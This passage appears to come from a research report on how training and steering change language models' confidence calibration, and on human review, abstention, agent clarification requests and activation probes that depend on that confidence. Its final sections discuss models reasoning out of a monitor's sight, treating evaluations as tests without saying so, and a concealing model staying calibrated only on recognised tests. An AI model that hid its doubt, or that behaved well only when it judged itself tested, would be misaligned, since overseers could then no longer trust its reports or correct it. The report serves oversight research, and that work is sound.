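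### What each pattern of results supports

| Result after the intervention | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| ECE falls, accuracy rises, AUROC stays flat | The answers improved, but the model is no better at recognising its errors |
| ECE rises, AUROC stays flat, rescaling restores ECE | The confidence scale changed, and users can correct it on similar questions |
| AUROC falls, but not on questions with unchanged outcomes | The model corrected the errors it could already recognise |
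| AUROC falls on questions with unchanged outcomes too | That signal lost information about which answers are right |
| AUROC falls for stated confidence but not for token probability | The model still has the information but no longer reports it |
| ECE is low and AUROC is near 0.5 | Confidence matches average accuracy and cannot identify errors |
| Coverage rises along the old curve of right and wrong answers | The model became more willing to answer, with no loss of discrimination |
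| Random vectors of equal size have the same effect | The effect comes from disturbing the network, not from the chosen direction |
| Calibration worsens only on unfamiliar subjects | A correction fitted on familiar questions will not be enough |
| Hedges disappear, sample agreement rises, accuracy stays flat | The wording still matches the samples, but both are now overconfident |

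## Oversight that relies on the model to say when it is unsure

People can't check everything a language model writes, so many systems use the model's own uncertainty to choose what to check. When the model is unsure, a content filter passes the case to a human moderator or a larger model, a question-answering system declines to answer, and a coding agent stops to ask its user. An intervention that makes the model more confident reduces all of these checks, whether or not the model has become more accurate.

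### A review rule applied to models A, B and C

Suppose a company reviews every answer with confidence below 85%. If a review costs $r$ and an error that nobody catches costs $L$, leaving an answer unchecked costs $(1-c)L$ on average, where $c$ is a calibrated confidence. A review is therefore worth its cost when

$$c < 1 - \frac{r}{L}$$

With a review at £15 and an error at £100, the threshold is 85%.

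Models A, B and C from the first section each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly. If the reviewers catch every error they see, the results are:

| Model and threshold | Answers reviewed | Errors let through | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, 85% | 50 | 5 | £1,250 |
| B, 85% | 0 | 40 | £4,000 |
| C, 85% | 100 | 0 | £1,500 |
| B, 95% | 50 | 5 | £1,250 |

Under the 85% rule, B costs the most, even more than C, because C's constant 60% confidence at least gets every answer reviewed. Raising the threshold to 95% fixes B completely, but no threshold can sort C's answers, because they all have the same confidence. The 95% threshold would be wrong for A because it would send all 100 answers for review, so a company that changes its model may have to change its threshold too.

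An intervention that turned A into B would add errors, all of them in answers that nobody had reviewed. It would look like an improvement at first because the review queue would empty.

The content-moderation results of Yaldiz and colleagues show how few errors such a rule can catch. After correctness-reward RL, Qwen3-8B judged whether prompts were safe with 88.8% accuracy and an ECE of 0.107. If it was overconfident in every confidence group, its average confidence was 99.5%. At most 3.4% of its decisions could then have had confidence below 85%, so the rule would have missed at least two thirds of the errors. The starting model's average confidence was also about 99%. SFT reached almost the same accuracy as RL with an average confidence of about 92%, so more of its decisions could fall below the threshold.

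Newer commercial models can have the same problem with stated confidence. In Dai and Wang's tests, about 14 of every 100 answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro were wrong but had the top confidence rating. No threshold can separate these errors from the correct answers with the same rating.

### How people respond to confident wording

Most chatbots show no confidence score, so readers have to decide from the wording what to check. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a small version of GPT-4o, then estimate how likely each answer was to be right. With the models' ordinary explanations, these estimates had an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60. Confidence scores calculated from the models' token probabilities reached 0.75 to 0.78, so the probabilities contained information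 that the explanations did not convey.

The participants gave their lowest estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and their highest when it began with "I am sure". Longer explanations also raised their estimates but did not help them spot errors. When the researchers kept only the cases where the wording matched the model's confidence, the participants' estimates were better calibrated and distinguished right answers from wrong ones more accurately.

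However, participants' own answers did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of the same questions. They were not experts, and knowing that an answer was doubtful did not give them the right one. The review example assumed perfect reviewers, but reviewers like these participants would leave most of the 35 errors among A's flagged answers uncorrected.

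Uncertainty scores may not help people answer correctly, even when they can look things up. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of them wrong. Everyone could follow links or search the web. One group saw no uncertainty scores, and the others saw scores for the whole answer, each step of the reasoning or each word. Participants were right 65.7% of the time without scores and 61.7% to 64.8% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

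The scores did change how people behaved. Scores for each word raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%. Scores for each reasoning step reduced how often participants clicked a link, from 56% of questions to 32%, and how often they searched the web, from 34% to 25%. Participants seem to have relied on the model's own uncertainty scores instead of checking its answers elsewhere.

This is weaker evidence against showing uncertainty than it may seem, because the researchers deliberately did not select for good scores, and they note that such scores are often overconfident. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* cites experiments in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved people's accuracy. Expressed doubt probably helps when it is accurate and the reader has the time and knowledge to act on it. An intervention that damages calibration makes that doubt inaccurate,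 and readers are unlikely to notice.

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) measured how often models' strongly confident answers are wrong. They prompted GPT-4o to add an expression of certainty or doubt to its answers to MMLU questions in five languages. About 15% of its strongly confident answers were wrong, from 11% in English to 18% in Mandarin. For Llama 3.1, the error rate among such answers was 39% for the 70-billion-parameter model and 49% for the 8-billion-parameter model.

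Readers take plain statements as confident, according to *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), and Rathi and colleagues cite earlier work in which people relied even more on plain statements than on strongly confident ones. Preference training that only removes hedges could therefore make people check a model's answers less. The effect may also depend on the language. GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English, but bilingual participants were also more likely to ignore a hedge in Japanese, so the extra hedging protected them less than it might seem.

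### How often leading models abstain

A model that abstains whenever it might be wrong needs no reviewer, but it has to withhold many right answers. Yona and colleagues surveyed published AUROCs for confidence signals on realistic factual questions and found that most were between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC at the low end of this range had to withhold about half of its right answers to reduce errors to 5%. At 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%. The share withheld fell below 5% only at an AUROC of 0.95 or more, which they say no current method reaches on questions that depend on detailed knowledge.

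Yona and colleagues plotted published results from 2025 for leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions. Most of the models declined few questions and made many errors. Those that declined more often were more accurate when they answered but gave fewer right answers overall, and no model did well on both measures. These results predate the leading models of late 2026, which may have more factual knowledge without being any better at detecting its limits.

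Yona and colleagues also cite studies in which longer reasoning increased factual errors and made models abstain less. This and Yoon and colleagues' finding that reasoning models are better at stating their confidence can both hold, because abstention and stated confidence are separate signals. A model could give an answer with a well-calibrated confidence of 40% when declining would have been better.

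Models also differ widely in how readily they abstain. With the same prompt, Gemma 3 27B abstained on 27% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on only 4%, too few for Kumaran and colleagues to include Llama in their analysis. Such comparisons can't show what any one intervention did, because the models differ in size, data and every stage of their training. Better evidence of cause comes from the steering experiment on Gemma, which cut abstention to 7% without giving the model new knowledge.

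### Agents that stop to ask

An agent can express doubt by stopping to consult its user. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On the most complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it.

These questions matter more as users hand over control. New users let Claude Code act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising. In data from Anthropic's other customers, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. An intervention that made an agent ask fewer questions would therefore weaken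 a safeguard where people check the agent's work least.

Anthropic takes the rise in questions on complex tasks as a sign that Claude has some calibration about its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Claude stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Another 12% of stops were to request passwords or access, and 11% were to get approval for an action. An agent could stop for any of these reasons while completely sure of its own work, which supports Anthropic's caution.

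It is more dangerous when an agent makes a wrong assumption and carries on, and a count of its questions would miss this. The interruptions offer some indirect evidence, since 32% of them supplied missing technical context or corrections, some of which Claude could perhaps have asked for. A direct test would compare how often the agent's work was wrong when it did and didn't ask questions, on tasks of similar difficulty, because complex tasks give an agent both more to ask about and more ways to fail.

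### Replacing or checking the model's doubt

The simplest remedy is to retest the model after every change and fit a new threshold. This fixes Model B but not Model C, and it corrects only a numerical score. If the model's wording has also become too confident, it will still mislead readers.

Random audits can reveal a problem between tests. Under the 85% rule, 10% of Model A's unreviewed answers are wrong, compared with 40% of Model B's. Suppose the company checks 20 random unreviewed answers from a large stream and investigates if it finds five or more errors. It would detect B's problem about 95% of the time and raise a false alarm over A about 4% of the time. The audit works even if the model's confidence is useless, because the company picks from the unreviewed answers at random.

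Another option is to ignore the model's stated confidence and use a probe to estimate confidence from its activations. Subramani and colleagues tried this on six models and three kinds of task. The table shows their EURO score, averaged over all thresholds, with 1 being perfect. The middle column is for a regression that recalibrates token probability without using the activations, and the last column is for the best of several probes.

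| Task | Token probability | Recalibrated | Best probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU questions | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Choosing software tools | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Summarising scientific papers | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |

A model that is right half the time would score 0.75 by always reporting 50% confidence, so the scores look better than they are. Recalibration accounts for most of the gain on all three tasks. The further gain from the probe is largest on tool use and close to zero on summaries.

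It is less clear whether a probe still works after an intervention. For steering, part of the answer follows from the arithmetic. A linear probe with weights $w$ gives an activation $h$ the score $w \cdot h$. Adding a steering vector changes this to

$$w \cdot (h + \alpha v) = w \cdot h + \alpha\,(w \cdot v)$$

The last term is the same for every question, so steering shifts all the scores at the steered layer by the same amount and keeps their order. The scores hardly move if the probe and the vector are nearly at right angles, as Miao and Ungar's directions for accuracy and stated confidence were. Both results hold only at that layer and only while the model's answers stay the same.

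The effects of further training are harder to predict because it changes how the network computes its activations. There is little direct evidence. Yona and colleagues report that probes for truthfulness generalise poorly, while the correction in CORAL, which also reads activations, did carry over to unfamiliar questions, but neither finding is about a changed model. A developer could test the effect by running the old probe on the changed model and then training a new one on it. If only the new probe works, the model still represents the information, but differently. If both fail, the information may be gone, or it may be in a form or a layer that the probes can't read.

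AI companies also read activations to detect unwanted behaviour, and the need for this is growing. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that monitors that read only a model's output may catch less as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better at such unwritten reasoning than its earlier models, and OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic already runs monitors that use internal activity, but its interpretability team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. These judgements are a reason not to make a confidence probe the only check,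 although they are not specifically about such probes, which have the easier job of predicting whether an answer is right.

Some checks don't depend on the model's internal state. A developer can run the code that an agent has written, or require approval for any irreversible action. An overconfident agent could not avoid this rule by failing to ask. The rule would also cause few interruptions, since Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions by its customers' agents appear irreversible. However, Claude classified the actions for this estimate, and Anthropic cannot see everything that happens after them. People can check factual answers against cited sources, but only if they open them. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that access to sources may help people identify wrong answers, but that citations can also increase trust when they give the answer little support.

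### Lost calibration and concealment

A confident wrong answer doesn't show that the model is hiding anything. If neither the model's stated confidence nor a good probe can separate its right answers from its wrong ones, it may have no internal doubt. If the probe can separate them but the stated confidence can't, the model has information that it isn't reporting. That still doesn't show concealment, because training with a reward model that favours high confidence ratings, like those Leng and colleagues tested, could lead a model to report 95% every time without any aim of misleading people.

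Research on "confessions" suggests that the two problems need different remedies. Yona and colleagues cite work in which training models to admit intentional violations of safety rules did not carry over to factual errors. Their explanation is that a model cannot learn to report errors it doesn't represent internally. Better knowledge or an outside check would help such a model, but more honesty would not.

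Calibration scores cannot provide evidence of concealment, so it has to come from elsewhere. One sign would be that a model admits doubt less often when doing so has a penalty, such as losing permission to continue a task. Another would be internal activity representing something the model leaves out of its answer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a way to look for the second sign. One copy of a model learns to describe an activation in words, and another learns to reconstruct the activation from the description, so a description scores well only if it preserves the information. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, these descriptions indicated that the model sometimes treated a situation as a test without saying so, and other methods supported this reading. Leaving something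 unsaid is not always deceptive, but a confidence score would not contain this information.

Researchers disagree about whether such methods could catch a model that was trying to deceive its overseers. One argument for them is that a model could fake its words much more easily than its internal processes. *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI* rejects the conclusion that only interpretability can provide highly reliable safeguards. It says the argument holds other methods to a stricter standard than interpretability, and calls this "an isolated demand for rigor".

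The distinction also affects how far developers can trust a recalibrated score. Recalibration assumes that confidence and accuracy are related in the same way on the test questions as in later use. This is reasonable for an ordinary overconfident model if the test questions are similar to the ones it gets later. But a model that was concealing something could be well calibrated on questions it recognised as a test and misleading elsewhere, so developers would also need to check a random sample of its real work.
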